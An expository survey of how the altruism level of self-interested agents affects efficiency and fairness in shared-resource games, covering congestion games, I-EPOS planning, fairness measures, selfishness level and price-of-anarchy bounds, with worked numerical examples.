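# How the degree of altruism in self-interested agents affects group welfare and fairness when they share a limited resource

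## How an agent weighs its own cost against the group's

An agent's altruism level is the weight it gives to its whole group's outcome relative to its own when it makes a choice. At level 0 the agent is fully selfish, and at level 1 it is fully altruistic. The agent may be a person, or a program that chooses a route, a charging time or a catch of fish on someone's behalf. The altruism level matters most when agents share a limited resource, because each agent's choice then affects what the others get. In that case, the level affects both how well the group does as a whole and how evenly its members share the cost.

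### Shared resources and social dilemmas

A shared resource is something several agents use that becomes less useful to each of them as the others use it more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of many AI systems interacting, lists communication networks, web services, roads and natural resources as examples that companies might let AI agents use or manage.

Every choice about a shared resource has two costs. The agent's own cost is what the agent itself bears, such as a longer trip or a washing machine that runs at three in the morning. The group cost measures how well the whole system performs, such as total travel time or the height of the evening power peak. Engineers often call the agent's own cost "discomfort" or "local cost", and the group cost "inefficiency", "global cost" or "social cost".

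In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) names two familiar forms: the tragedy of the commons, in which users exhaust a shared stock, and the public goods dilemma, in which members contribute too little to something that benefits everyone. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, describe a simple public goods game. Each player may pay any part of their money into a pot, which an authority multiplies by a fixed factor and divides equally among the players. With four players, ten coins each and a factor of two, each coin paid in becomes two, but the contributor gets back only half a coin, so every player does better by keeping it. If all four keep their coins, each finishes with ten instead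 of the twenty they would have had if everyone had paid in everything.

### Stable outcomes

When nobody contributes to the pot, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium; here it is also called a stable outcome. Several agents might still do better by changing their choices together. Agents also may never reach an equilibrium. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, call the assumption that they will very suspect for agents with limited computing power, since finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard.

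Much of the theory concerns congestion games. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) defines these as games in which each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved that such a game with selfish players always has at least one equilibrium in which each player settles on a single option.

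In a simple example, four cars have to cross a town by one of two roads. The narrow road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and the wide road always takes four minutes. If all four cars take the narrow road, each trip takes four minutes, for a total of 16, and no driver gains by switching. Two cars on each road would reduce the total to 12 (two trips of two minutes and two of four), but selfish drivers won't keep to that division, because either driver on the wide road could switch and arrive after three minutes. Three cars on the narrow road and one on the wide road is also stable, with a total of 13.

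The price of anarchy is the group cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible group cost. For the four cars, it is 16/12, or about 1.33. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and is 13/12, or about 1.08.

### The altruism level

Write a for the altruism level. An agent at level a picks the option that minimises

(1 − a) × own cost + a × group cost.

Chen and colleagues use this objective, including in the journal version of their paper, *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) uses the same formula, with the total delay of all agents as the group cost. In studies that count payoffs instead of costs, the agent maximises the corresponding sum.

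If switching would raise an agent's own cost by d and lower the group cost by r, the agent switches when a × r exceeds (1 − a) × d, or equivalently when a exceeds d / (d + r). In the town with three cars on the narrow road, a driver who leaves it for the wide road travels four minutes instead of three, so d is 1. The group's total falls from 13 minutes to 12, so r is also 1. The driver therefore leaves only if a is above 1/2.

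The formula is narrower than the everyday idea of altruism. An altruistic agent responds to the others' actual costs, but not to the satisfaction or regret they feel from their own altruism. Chen and colleagues also judge the result by actual costs, so satisfaction from making sacrifices doesn't count as a benefit to the group. In the formula, an agent gives everyone else's costs the same weight, whereas Bilò studies players who have a separate weight for each of the others.

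An agent's level of altruism need not reflect a generous motive, either. Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, assume that agents accept discomfort for the system's sake because of some incentive, which may be internal or monetary. Apt and Schäfer make the link to money exact with a scheme in which a designer redistributes the group's total payoff without adding to it. If four selfish players each keep one fifth of their own payoff and receive one fifth of the group's total, they choose exactly as four players at a = 1/2 would. A high level can therefore describe a generous household, a program with a certain setting, or selfish agents in a well-designed profit-sharing scheme.

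### One idea in several notations

The literature has no agreed notation, and the same letter can have opposite meanings. Hoefer and Skopalik use β for altruism. In I-EPOS (Iterative Economic Planning and Optimized Selections), a decentralised planning method in which agents revise their choices over repeated rounds, β is the weight on the agent's own cost. An agent with β = 1 is therefore fully altruistic in congestion theory but fully selfish in I-EPOS.

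I-EPOS agents choose among plans, each a list of numbers for how much of the resource the agent would use at each time or place. *A Self-Integration Testbed for Decentralized Socio-technical Systems* (2020) sets out three weights: α on unfairness, β on own cost, and the remainder, 1 − α − β, on group cost. *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars and measures group cost by how unevenly traffic is spread across streets. The altruism level is 1 − β when α is zero, but once α is above zero the agent weighs both group cost and unfairness, and no single number describes its altruism. Nikolić and colleagues count a high weight on either one as altruistic.

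Caragiannis and co-authors proposed a version in which the agent weighs its own cost against only the other agents' costs. If w is the weight on the others, the agent minimises (1 − w) × own cost + w × (sum of all costs − own cost), which equals (1 − 2w) × own cost + w × sum of all costs. Dividing by 1 − w gives the standard objective with a = w / (1 − w) and does not change the agent's decisions. Chen and colleagues state this conversion for w up to 1/2. Chen and Kempe divide the group's total by the number of agents, n, before weighing it, in a model that Apt and Schäfer compare with the others. Apt and Schäfer themselves leave own cost at full weight and add the group's total multiplied by a factor that can grow without limit.

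| Model | What the agent minimises | Altruism level a | a when the model's weight is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues; Hoefer and Skopalik | (1 − w) × own cost + w × group cost | w | 1/2 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own cost + w × sum of all costs | w / (1 + w) | 1/3 |
| Chen and Kempe | (1 − w) × own cost + (w / n) × sum of all costs | w / (w + n(1 − w)) | 1 / (n + 1) |
| Caragiannis and co-authors | (1 − w) × own cost + w × sum of the others' costs | w / (1 − w), for w up to 1/2 | 1 |
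| I-EPOS | β × average own cost + α × unfairness + (1 − α − β) × group cost | 1 − β, if α = 0 | 1/2 |

The last column shows that a weight of one half represents different degrees of altruism in different models. Among a hundred agents, it amounts to a level of about 0.01 for Chen and Kempe and to full altruism for Caragiannis and co-authors. Weights above one half in the latter model correspond to no value of a, and they describe agents who put more weight on others than on themselves. Chen and colleagues exclude such agents because they take altruism to mean caring about others at most as much as about oneself.

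### Whether a full altruist still counts itself

The conversions don't account for whether the group cost includes the altruist's own cost. In a congestion game it usually does, because the group cost is the sum of everyone's costs. At a = 1, the altruist therefore gives a minute of its own time the same weight as a minute of anyone else's.

In the four-car example, the total travel time is 12 minutes when two cars use each road. If a fully altruistic driver on the narrow road switched to the other road, the driver's own trip would grow from two minutes to four, and the one remaining driver would save a minute. The total would rise to 13 minutes, so the altruist stays. A driver who counted only the others' time (w = 1 for Caragiannis and co-authors) would switch, because that would save the remaining driver a minute without delaying anyone else, but the group as a whole would be worse off.

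In most I-EPOS studies, the group cost is load imbalance, measured as the variance of street use or of power demand over the day. This measure leaves out the agents' discomfort, so an agent with a = 1 will accept any detour or inconvenience that smooths the load even slightly. Results about "fully altruistic agents" in I-EPOS therefore apply to agents that ignore their own discomfort, while those in congestion games apply to agents that weigh their own cost equally with everyone else's. The definition by Chen and colleagues allows some group costs other than the sum of individual costs, since it requires only that the group cost never exceed that sum.

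In a congestion game, a driver's own cost changes when other drivers move, but the cost of an I-EPOS plan to its agent, such as the length of the trip or the inconvenience of the schedule, doesn't depend on what others choose. If every agent in I-EPOS acts selfishly, each gets the plan that suits it best, and nobody is worse off as measured by own cost. The situation becomes a social dilemma only if the resulting imbalance harms the agents in a way that their own costs omit, such as through a blackout or a traffic jam. I-EPOS may therefore overstate the sacrifice that altruism requires, because it counts the increase in an agent's own cost but leaves out any later benefit to the same agent.

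### Measuring how evenly the burden falls

Unfairness is how much the agents' own costs, or their rewards, differ from one agent to another. Three measures of it recur, and the costs 2, 2 and 4, which have a mean of 8/3 (about 2.67), illustrate all three.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 4/9, 4/9 and 16/9, which average 8/9, so the standard deviation is 0.94. Nikolíc and colleagues use this measure as the unfairness term in the I-EPOS objective.

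The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, is the average absolute difference between two agents divided by twice the mean. A value of zero means perfect equality. Three agents form nine ordered pairs, counting each agent paired with itself. Four of these pairs differ by 2 and the other five have no difference, so the average difference is 8/9. Dividing this by twice the mean, 16/3, gives 1/6, or about 0.17.

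Jain's index, by contrast, rises with equality and reaches 1 when all shares are equal. It is the square of the sum divided by n times the sum of the squares, here 64 / (3 × 24), or 0.89. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) devised it for computer networks in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*. In their example, someone divides 20 dollars equally among 10 of 100 people, and the index is 0.10, the share of people who received money. Applied to costs, 0.10 could mean that a tenth of the agents bear the whole cost equally. The lowest possible value is 1/n, so with three agents the index cannot fall below 0.33.

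Some of the measures depend on the unit used. Jain and colleagues point out that allocations of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4, which becomes 40,000 in pennies. The standard deviation also changes, though less. For costs of 2, 2 and 4 minutes it is 0.94, and in seconds it is about 57. Standard deviations can therefore be compared across studies only if the costs share a unit. The Gini coefficient and Jain's index do not change with the unit.

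Adding the same amount to everyone has the reverse effect. If each of the three agents bears ten more units of cost, their costs become 12, 12 and 14. The standard deviation stays at 0.94, while the Gini coefficient drops to 0.04 and Jain's index rises to 0.99. Jain and colleagues prove that equal additions never lower their index, and they regard this as a merit. It probably is one for goods, because an extra dollar for everyone makes an old difference matter less. For costs it is awkward, because a system can look fairer just by raising everyone's costs.

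One has to decide what to equalise before measuring fairness. Jain and colleagues leave that choice open, and their network example shows that it affects the score. Several users send data along the same path, but some are allowed more packets in transit at once than others. All of them wait equally long for a response, so the fairness index for response time is 1, the maximum. Throughput is proportional to the number of packets in transit, so if the largest allowance is three times the smallest, the index for throughput can fall to 0.75.

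### Three agents, two time slots

*Discrete-choice Multi-agent Optimization* (Majumdar, Qin and Pournaras, 2023) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Three agents each choose between two plans. Each plan is a pair of numbers, which can stand for power used by day and by night.

- A chooses [3, 5] or [2, 7].
- B chooses [1, 3] or [5, 2].
- C chooses [6, 2] or [3, 5].

An agent's own cost is the difference between the two numbers in its chosen plan, so [3, 5] has a cost of 2 and [2, 7] has a cost of 5. The group cost is the difference between the two totals across all agents. Selfish agents choose the plans with the smaller differences, here [3, 5], [1, 3] and [3, 5], each with an own cost of 2. All three plans put most of the use into the night, so the totals are [7, 13] and the group cost is 6.

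Now a rises from zero, equally for all three agents. If B alone switches, the totals become [11, 12]. B's own cost rises by 1 and the gap shrinks by 5, so by the switching rule B switches once a exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. If C alone switches, the totals become [10, 10]. C's own cost rises by 2 and the gap shrinks by 6, so C switches once a exceeds 2/(2 + 6), or 1/4. A never switches first, because its other plan is worse both for itself and for the group.

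With two plans per agent, there are eight combinations. Four are unstable at every level of altruism, because in each some agent can lower both its own cost and the group's. Here are the other four.

| Totals | Who has left the selfish plan | Group cost | Own costs of A, B, C | Stable when a is | Standard deviation | Gini | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 13] | nobody | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | at most 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
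| [11, 12] | B | 1 | 2, 3, 2 | at least 1/6 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| [10, 10] | C | 0 | 2, 2, 4 | at least 1/4 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| [13, 11] | A, B and C | 2 | 5, 3, 4 | at least 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

C closes the gap completely but doubles its own cost, while A and B, which are just as altruistic, give up nothing. The burden falls on C only because it happens to have the plan that fits. Going down the first three rows, each improvement for the group makes the burden less even on all three measures. The same thing can happen in larger systems. *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (2025), which uses I-EPOS to schedule household electricity, notes that some agents may be left with poor comfort even after the method has minimised the group cost, because each agent has only a limited set of plans.

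The fourth row shows why a fairness score alone is a poor guide. The outcome [13, 11] is fairer than [10, 10] on every measure, but A and B both have higher costs, C's cost is the same, and the group cost is higher. It is fairer only because A's and B's costs have risen closer to C's or past it.

The fourth row is also stable under full altruism, as are [11, 12] and [10, 10]. Three agents who care only about the group cost can therefore end up with a gap of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how they got there. If they start from the selfish outcome with a above 1/4, both B and C are willing to switch. If C moves first, the group reaches [10, 10]. If B moves first, the group reaches [11, 12] and stays there, because a switch by C would then raise the gap from 1 to 5.

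With a above 1/2, a worse outcome is possible. Suppose B and C respond to the same imbalance by switching simultaneously, overshooting to [14, 9]. If A acts next, it takes its uncomfortable plan to correct the overshoot, and the group arrives at [13, 11]. Every agent has now made a sacrifice, their own costs total 12 instead of 6, and no agent can improve the outcome alone. More generally, Hoefer and Skopalik describe how, when all agents are full altruists, the equilibria are the outcomes that no single change of choice can improve, and in some congestion games these include suboptimal outcomes.

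More altruism therefore doesn't steadily improve the worst stable outcome. As a rises in the example, the largest gap among the stable outcomes falls from 6 to 1 and then rises to 2. The price of anarchy can't be used to measure this, because it would require dividing by the lowest possible gap, which is zero. At a = 1, the three agents lack coordination, which more altruism would not provide.

The thresholds mean little as absolute numbers because they depend on how the objective counts an agent's own cost. Majumdar and colleagues, like Nikolíc and colleagues, use the average own cost of all agents. An agent's choice affects only its own entry in that average, so with three agents its own cost counts for a third of what it did before. This lowers B's threshold from 1/6 to 1/16 and C's from 1/4 to 1/10, though neither agent has become more generous. If one agent among a thousand faced the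 same trade as B, one unit of own cost against five of group cost, its threshold would be 1/5,001.

The scale of costs matters less in congestion games where the group cost is the sum of all costs. Apt and Schäfer prove that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the level of altruism at which the best outcome becomes stable, since the group's total grows by the same factor. I-EPOS lacks this property when own cost is a preference score and group cost is a variance in a different unit. In all three of Nikolíc and colleagues' datasets, group cost was of a different order of magnitude from own cost and unfairness, and it dominated the agents' choices until its weight was close to zero.

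An altruism level of 0.5 in an I-EPOS simulation is therefore a different quantity from a level of 0.5 in a theorem about congestion games, even after conversion. Multiplying the group cost by a positive number moves every threshold between 0 and 1 but preserves their order, so B still gives way before C, and the same stable outcomes appear in the same sequence as a rises. Across studies, it makes more sense to compare those sequences, and what each step adds to the costs of the agents who take it, than the levels at which the steps occur.

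## Proofs about how much altruism makes the best outcome stable

In the three-agent example, the perfectly balanced outcome became stable once the altruism level a reached 1/4. For any game, we can ask how low a can be while the group's best outcome is still an equilibrium. At a = 1 the best outcome is always stable, because an agent that cares only about the group's result can't improve on it.

Apt and Schäfer add λ times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. They define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest λ at which some equilibrium is also a best outcome. Since a = λ / (1 + λ), a selfishness level of 1 means a = 1/2 and a selfishness level of 3 means a = 3/4. The selfishness level describes the game's payoffs, not how selfish the players are. A high level means that players need a lot of altruism for a best outcome to be an equilibrium.

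If a best outcome is stable at one level of altruism, it is stable at every higher level. More altruism can also make bad outcomes stable, as it did with the three agents.

### The most tempting deviation

Suppose all agents are playing their part in the best outcome, and one of them could gain g by deviating, at a net loss of l to the group. By the switching rule, the agent stays if a is at least g / (g + l). Apt and Schäfer call g / l the appeal factor of the deviation, and they prove that the selfishness level equals the largest appeal factor of any agent's deviation. If several outcomes tie for best, the level is that of the one that needs the least altruism to be stable.

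In the town with four cars, a driver who leaves the best division by switching to the narrow road saves one minute and adds one minute to the total, so the appeal factor is 1. No driver gains from any other move, so the best division is stable when a is at least 1/2.

This threshold has no fixed relation to the price of stability. Apt and Schäfer construct a game for every pair of a positive selfishness level and a price of stability above 1.

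### Congestion and cost-sharing games

Every congestion game with finitely many players and options has a finite selfishness level, so some a below 1 is always enough. How far below depends on the delays. Apt and Schäfer work out a limit for games in which all players have the same options, each uses a single resource, and delays grow in a straight line with the number of users. The selfishness level is then at most

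½ × (D − d) / ((1 − δ) × k) − ½,

or zero if this is negative. Here D and d are the longest and shortest delays that a lone user would meet on any resource, and k is the smallest amount, above zero, by which an extra user lengthens a delay. The number δ approaches 1 when moving one player away from the best division costs the group almost nothing. For the four cars, D is 4, d is 1, k is 1 and δ is 0, which gives a limit of 1, exactly the level found above.

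Because of the term 1 − δ, the threshold can be close to full altruism. Suppose two drivers can choose between a road that always takes 2.9 minutes and a road that takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. The best division is one car on each, for a total of 3.9 minutes. The driver on the slower road could save 0.9 minutes by switching to the other road, and the total would rise by only 0.1, to 4. The driver therefore stays only if a is at least 0.9. If the slower road took 2.99 minutes, the threshold would be 0.99.

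No single level of altruism below 1 is therefore enough to make the best outcome stable in every congestion game. Bilò reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, showing that across all games with straight-line delays, the price of stability falls to 1 only when players weigh their own and others' delays equally (a = 1). But the threshold can be high even when missing the best outcome does little harm, as with the two drivers, whose combined travel time rises by only a tenth of a minute.

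In a cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its fixed price, so each pays less when more people use it. If each player needs just one facility, the altruism level a required to make the best outcome stable is at most 1 − 2 × (lowest price / highest price). Suppose two firms share a data line that costs 10, paying 5 each, and one of them could rent its own line for 2. Leaving would save that firm 3 but raise the two firms' joint spending from 10 to 12. The firm stays if a is at least 3/5, which matches the formula. If the most expensive facility costs no more than twice as much as the cheapest, the firms need no altruism, because half the highest price is then no more than the full price of any other facility.

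Neither limit depends on the number of players. The limit for cost sharing fails once a player can combine several facilities, because the total prices of two combinations may then differ very slightly, which pushes the threshold toward 1 again.

### Games in which nothing short of full altruism is enough

Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is infinite in a version of the tragedy of the commons, meaning that no a below 1 stabilises a best outcome. Each user takes a fraction of a resource, and each unit taken is worth 1 minus the total fraction that all users take. The group does best when total use is one half. Suppose two users take a quarter each, and one of them takes an extra 0.01. That user gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, so a would have to be at least 0.96 to prevent it. For an extra 0.001, a would have to be at least 0.996. The group's total is almost flat near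 its peak, so a little overuse barely reduces it but still benefits the user.

Altruism can remove nearly all of the loss even when the selfishness level is infinite. In the same model with n equally altruistic users, total use is 1 / (1 + a + (1 − a)/n) in the only equilibrium that leaves the resource any value. Ten selfish users take 91% of the resource and get a third of the best possible total payoff. At a = 1/2 they take 65% and get 92% of the best total payoff, and at a = 0.9 they get 99.8%. The selfishness level is still infinite because the best outcome is not exactly stable at any a below 1, however close the equilibrium comes to it.

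Two standard models of competing firms also have an infinite level. If two firms both charge the price that maximises their joint profit, either can undercut the other by a cent and take the whole market, with little change to their joint profit. The group here is only the firms, and its best outcome is a cartel, so their customers would not want more altruism of this kind.

A game can also have an infinite level because the players disagree about which of several best outcomes to choose. In matching pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses, so the total is always zero and every outcome is tied for best. In each outcome the loser would gain by switching, and because switching leaves the total unchanged, no weight below 1 on the total can prevent it. A game with finitely many options has an infinite level exactly when, in every best outcome, some player could gain by switching without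 lowering the total. If the players may randomise, the level of matching pennies drops to zero, because it is an equilibrium for both to toss a fair coin.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so a selfish player defects whatever the other does.

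With two players, an agent at level a in effect maximises its own payoff plus a times the other's. If the other player cooperates, defecting raises the agent's own payoff by T − R and lowers the other's by R − S. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when

a ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

The threshold is below 1 as long as 2R exceeds T + S, which is when mutual cooperation gives the pair a higher total payoff than one-sided defection. The threshold doesn't depend on P, because the payoff from mutual defection doesn't affect whether a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

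P affects whether the players reach the best outcome. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the threshold for an agent whose partner defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by P − S and raises the partner's by T − P, so the agent cooperates only if a is at least (P − S) / (T − P). This threshold can be higher or lower than the one for making the best outcome stable.

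| T, R, P, S | Mutual cooperation is stable from | Mutual defection is stable up to | Stable between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (no gap) |
| 2, 1, 0, −2 | 1/3 | 1 | both |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | one cooperates, the other defects |

In the second game, Hashidate's example, whether players cooperate depends on what they expect each other to do. Hashidate also considers players who know only their own altruism and think the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both equilibria under the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are. A player needs an altruism level of only 1/3 to cooperate if they expect cooperation, but a level of 1 if they expect defection.

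In the third game, more altruism at first makes the outcome less fair. As a rises past 1/4, the payoffs change from 1 each to 5 for one player and 0 for the other, and past 2/3 they become 3 each. The total rises from 2 to 5 to 6, but the Gini coefficient goes from 0 to 0.5, the highest possible for two players, and then back to 0. In the middle range, one player exploits the other although both are equally altruistic.

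A stricter standard requires every equilibrium to be a best outcome. Apt and Schäfer considered this standard and found that it often makes the required level of altruism infinite, even in harmless games. Suppose two players get 1 each when both choose A and nothing otherwise. The outcome in which both choose B is stable at every level of altruism, because neither player can improve matters by switching alone. Hoefer and Skopalik draw the same distinction in congestion games. They count how many full altruists are needed to make at least one equilibrium optimal and how many are needed to make all of them optimal. The second number is larger and may not exist.

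### A threshold based on logarithms

So far the group's result has been the sum of everyone's payoffs, which ignores how they are divided. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces every payoff, including the agent's own, with its logarithm. A full altruist then maximises the sum of the logarithms, a goal called proportional fairness. It penalises leaving anyone with very little, because the logarithm falls steeply as a payoff approaches zero.

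The derivation runs as before. Defecting against a cooperator raises the logarithm of the agent's own payoff by log(T/R) and lowers the other's by log(R/S), so mutual cooperation is stable when

a ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, this is 0.29/1.10, or 0.26, compared with 0.5 for plain sums. It takes less altruism to refrain from defecting because logarithms measure proportional changes, and defection raises the defector's payoff by a third while cutting the victim's by two thirds.

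The same property makes mutual defection harder to leave. An agent that starts cooperating alone halves its own payoff, from 2 to 1, and doubles the other's, from 2 to 4. The logarithm of its own payoff falls by exactly as much as the logarithm of the other's rises, so the agent prefers to switch only if a is above 1. Mutual defection therefore stays stable at every level below 1, and a full altruist is indifferent. With plain sums and the same payoffs, it stops being stable at 1/2. Between 0.26 and 0.5, mutual cooperation is stable under the logarithmic objective but not under plain sums. Between 0.5 and 1, agents using the logarithmic objective can remain in mutual defection that they would leave under plain sums.

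These numbers depend on the payoffs. Mutual defection stays stable at every level below 1 only if P² is at least T × S, and here both are 4. With P = 1.5, it would be stable only up to 0.41. Adding 10 to all four payoffs raises the logarithmic threshold from 0.26 to 0.44. The linear threshold stays at 0.5, because adding a constant to every payoff never changes the selfishness level, as Apt and Schäfer prove. The logarithmic version therefore suits payoffs with a natural zero, such as the number of apples agents collect in the learning experiments of Xu and colleagues.

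### Larger groups

In the public goods game, let n be the number of players and m the factor that multiplies the pot. A player who withholds one coin gains 1 − m/n, because the coin would have brought back only m/n, and the group loses m − 1. Full contribution is therefore stable when

a ≥ (1 − m/n) / ((1 − m/n) + (m − 1)) = (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For m = 2, the threshold rises with the number of players but stays below 1/2. It is 1/3 with four players, 0.44 with ten and 0.49 with a hundred. The gain and the loss from contributing don't depend on what the others contribute, so full contribution is the only equilibrium above the threshold.

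*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with diminishing returns, in which the authority multiplies the first part of each contribution by 4 and the rest by 2. With ten players, each contributes the first part once a reaches 0.17 and the full amount once a reaches 0.44, so moderate altruism between these two levels produces partial cooperation.

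In some games, a larger group needs less altruism. Apt and Schäfer analyse an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises every other player's by b. The threshold is c / (b(n − 1)). With c = 1 and b = 2, that is 0.5 for two players and about 0.005 for a hundred. The threshold falls because each added player receives the full benefit of every cooperative act. In the public goods game, added players instead split a fixed benefit into smaller shares.

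The rise from 0.44 to 0.49 in the public goods game is small, but it comes with a large increase in the total weight an agent gives to others. An agent at level a weights each other member's payoff a times as much as its own, so at 0.49 in a group of a hundred, the other 99 members' payoffs together count 49 times as much as the agent's own.

### The smallest transfer of rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure the required altruism by how much of its own reward an agent can keep. Before play, the agents make a binding agreement to give each other fixed shares of their rewards. If each keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, selfish agents make the same choices as agents with altruism a = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s). In the public goods game with m = 2, the best outcome is stable only if each agent keeps at most 20% of its reward with ten players, or 2% with a hundred.

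Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperating is best for each agent whatever the others do, a stricter test than Apt and Schäfer's. They illustrate the difference with a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps three fifths of its reward, which corresponds to a = 1/3, all three best outcomes are equilibria, but the players cannot know which of them should defect.

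The general method allows unequal transfers. It uses a table showing what share of each agent's reward goes to each agent, including itself. The shares can't be negative, and those from each agent's reward must add up to 1. Whatever the others choose, no agent may end up with more after transfers by defecting than by cooperating. Among the tables that meet these conditions, the method picks one that maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. The conditions are linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem.

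Suppose three agents form a ring, where each can either defect and gain 1 or cooperate and give 3 to the next agent. With equal transfers, each agent can keep at most three fifths of its reward if cooperation is to be stable, and it passes one fifth to each of the others. Defecting then brings an agent three fifths of 1, and cooperating brings it the same amount, one fifth of its neighbour's 3. But half of what each agent passes on goes to an agent whose choice doesn't affect it. The best table directs the whole transfer to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, so each agent can keep three quarters. Defecting then brings three quarters of 1, and cooperating brings the same amount, a quarter of 3.

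The advantage of targeting grows as the ring gets larger. In a ring of 100 agents, each could keep three quarters of its rewards with targeted transfers, but only about 3% with equal transfers. Targeting does not help if each act of cooperation benefits everyone else equally. It also does not help if one central agent deals with all the others, because that agent has to reward each of them.

The calculation becomes slow for large groups. With n players there are n × 2^(n−1) conditions, and in a test by Willis and colleagues the solving time roughly tripled with each added player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players. The agreement also requires a currency that all players value equally, and players may not want to sign it. In the game of chicken, where defecting is the better choice only against a cooperator, a player who expects the other to give way can get a payoff of 4 without an agreement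 and only 3 with one.

The smallest transfer isn't necessarily a fair one. Willis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and triple one player's payoffs, so that cooperation pays 9 and 3. The richer player can keep only half of its reward, or it will still be tempted to defect. A payment of 0.5 is enough to secure the poorer player's cooperation, but the richer player must give up another 4 to remove its own temptation. If the 4 also goes to the poorer player, both finish with 6, and the richer player may well object because it started with three times as much. Willis and colleagues suggest paying such surpluses to a neutral party, which would return them to the players who cooperated, in proportions agreed beforehand.

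## Proofs about the worst outcome when all agents are equally altruistic

A group that is altruistic enough to make its best outcome stable can still settle into a worse outcome that is also stable. The price of anarchy compares the worst stable outcome with the best possible one, and the price of stability does the same for the best stable outcome.

In the town with four cars, altruism lowers both the price of anarchy and the price of stability. When all four cars take the narrow road, a driver who switches to the wide road loses no time and shortens the others' trips. This arrangement is therefore not stable for any a above 0, and the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1.08. The best division becomes stable at a = 1/2, so the price of stability falls to 1. Above 1/2 no other outcome is stable, so the price of anarchy is also 1.

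Most proofs cover a whole class of games, and the price of anarchy of a class is that of its worst member. Chen and colleagues bring together the bounds for agents who all have the same altruism level. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) contains two of these results, one for congestion games in general and one for those in which every agent picks one resource from the same list. All the congestion results in the table except 1/a assume that delays grow linearly with the number of users.

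| Class of games | Price of anarchy | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, finitely many agents | (5 + 4a) / (2 + a) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n agents | n / (1 − a) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion, one resource each from the same list | 4 / (3 + a) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Congestion, infinitely many tiny agents | 4 / (3 + 2a − a²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
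| The same, with delays of almost any shape | 1/a | no limit | 2 | 1 |

None of these bounds can be lowered, because in each class some games reach the bound or come arbitrarily close to it.

### How altruists get stuck

Altruism can make the worst case worse because an altruist may refuse a switch that would help itself but hurt others, and so stay in an arrangement that a selfish agent would leave. Chen and colleagues show this with a three-player game whose delays depend on a. The version here has three drivers, A, B and C, and uses the delays for a = 1/2, doubled to give whole numbers.

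The town has three bridges and three streets, labeled A, B and C. Crossing a bridge takes three minutes for each car on it, and driving down a street takes two minutes for each car on it. Drivers A, B and C each have a short route, over the bridge and street with their own letter, and a long route, over the other two bridges and one other street (street B for driver A, street C for B, and street A for C).

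If everyone takes the short route, each trip takes 5 minutes and the total is 15 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, two cars share each bridge, each trip takes 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 minutes, and the total is 42, or 2.8 times as much.

Suppose A alone goes back to the short route. Bridge A now carries three cars and street A carries two, so A's trip takes 9 + 4 = 13 minutes, one less than before. B spends three more minutes on bridge A and three fewer on bridge C, so B's total is unchanged. C's time on the bridges is also unchanged, but C spends two more minutes on street A. The total travel time of all three rises from 42 to 43 minutes, so by the switching rule A stays on the long route if a is above 1/2.

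If A is selfish, it switches routes. B can then cut its trip from 14 minutes to 8 by returning to its short route, after which C can cut its trip from 16 to 5. The total travel time rises from 42 minutes to 43, then falls to 34 and finally to 15. Below a = 1/2, the short routes are the only stable outcome. Above 1/2, the long routes are stable too, because each driver stays on its long route to spare another driver two minutes, and all three travel nine minutes longer than necessary. The three agents with day and night plans could get stuck at full altruism for the same reason.

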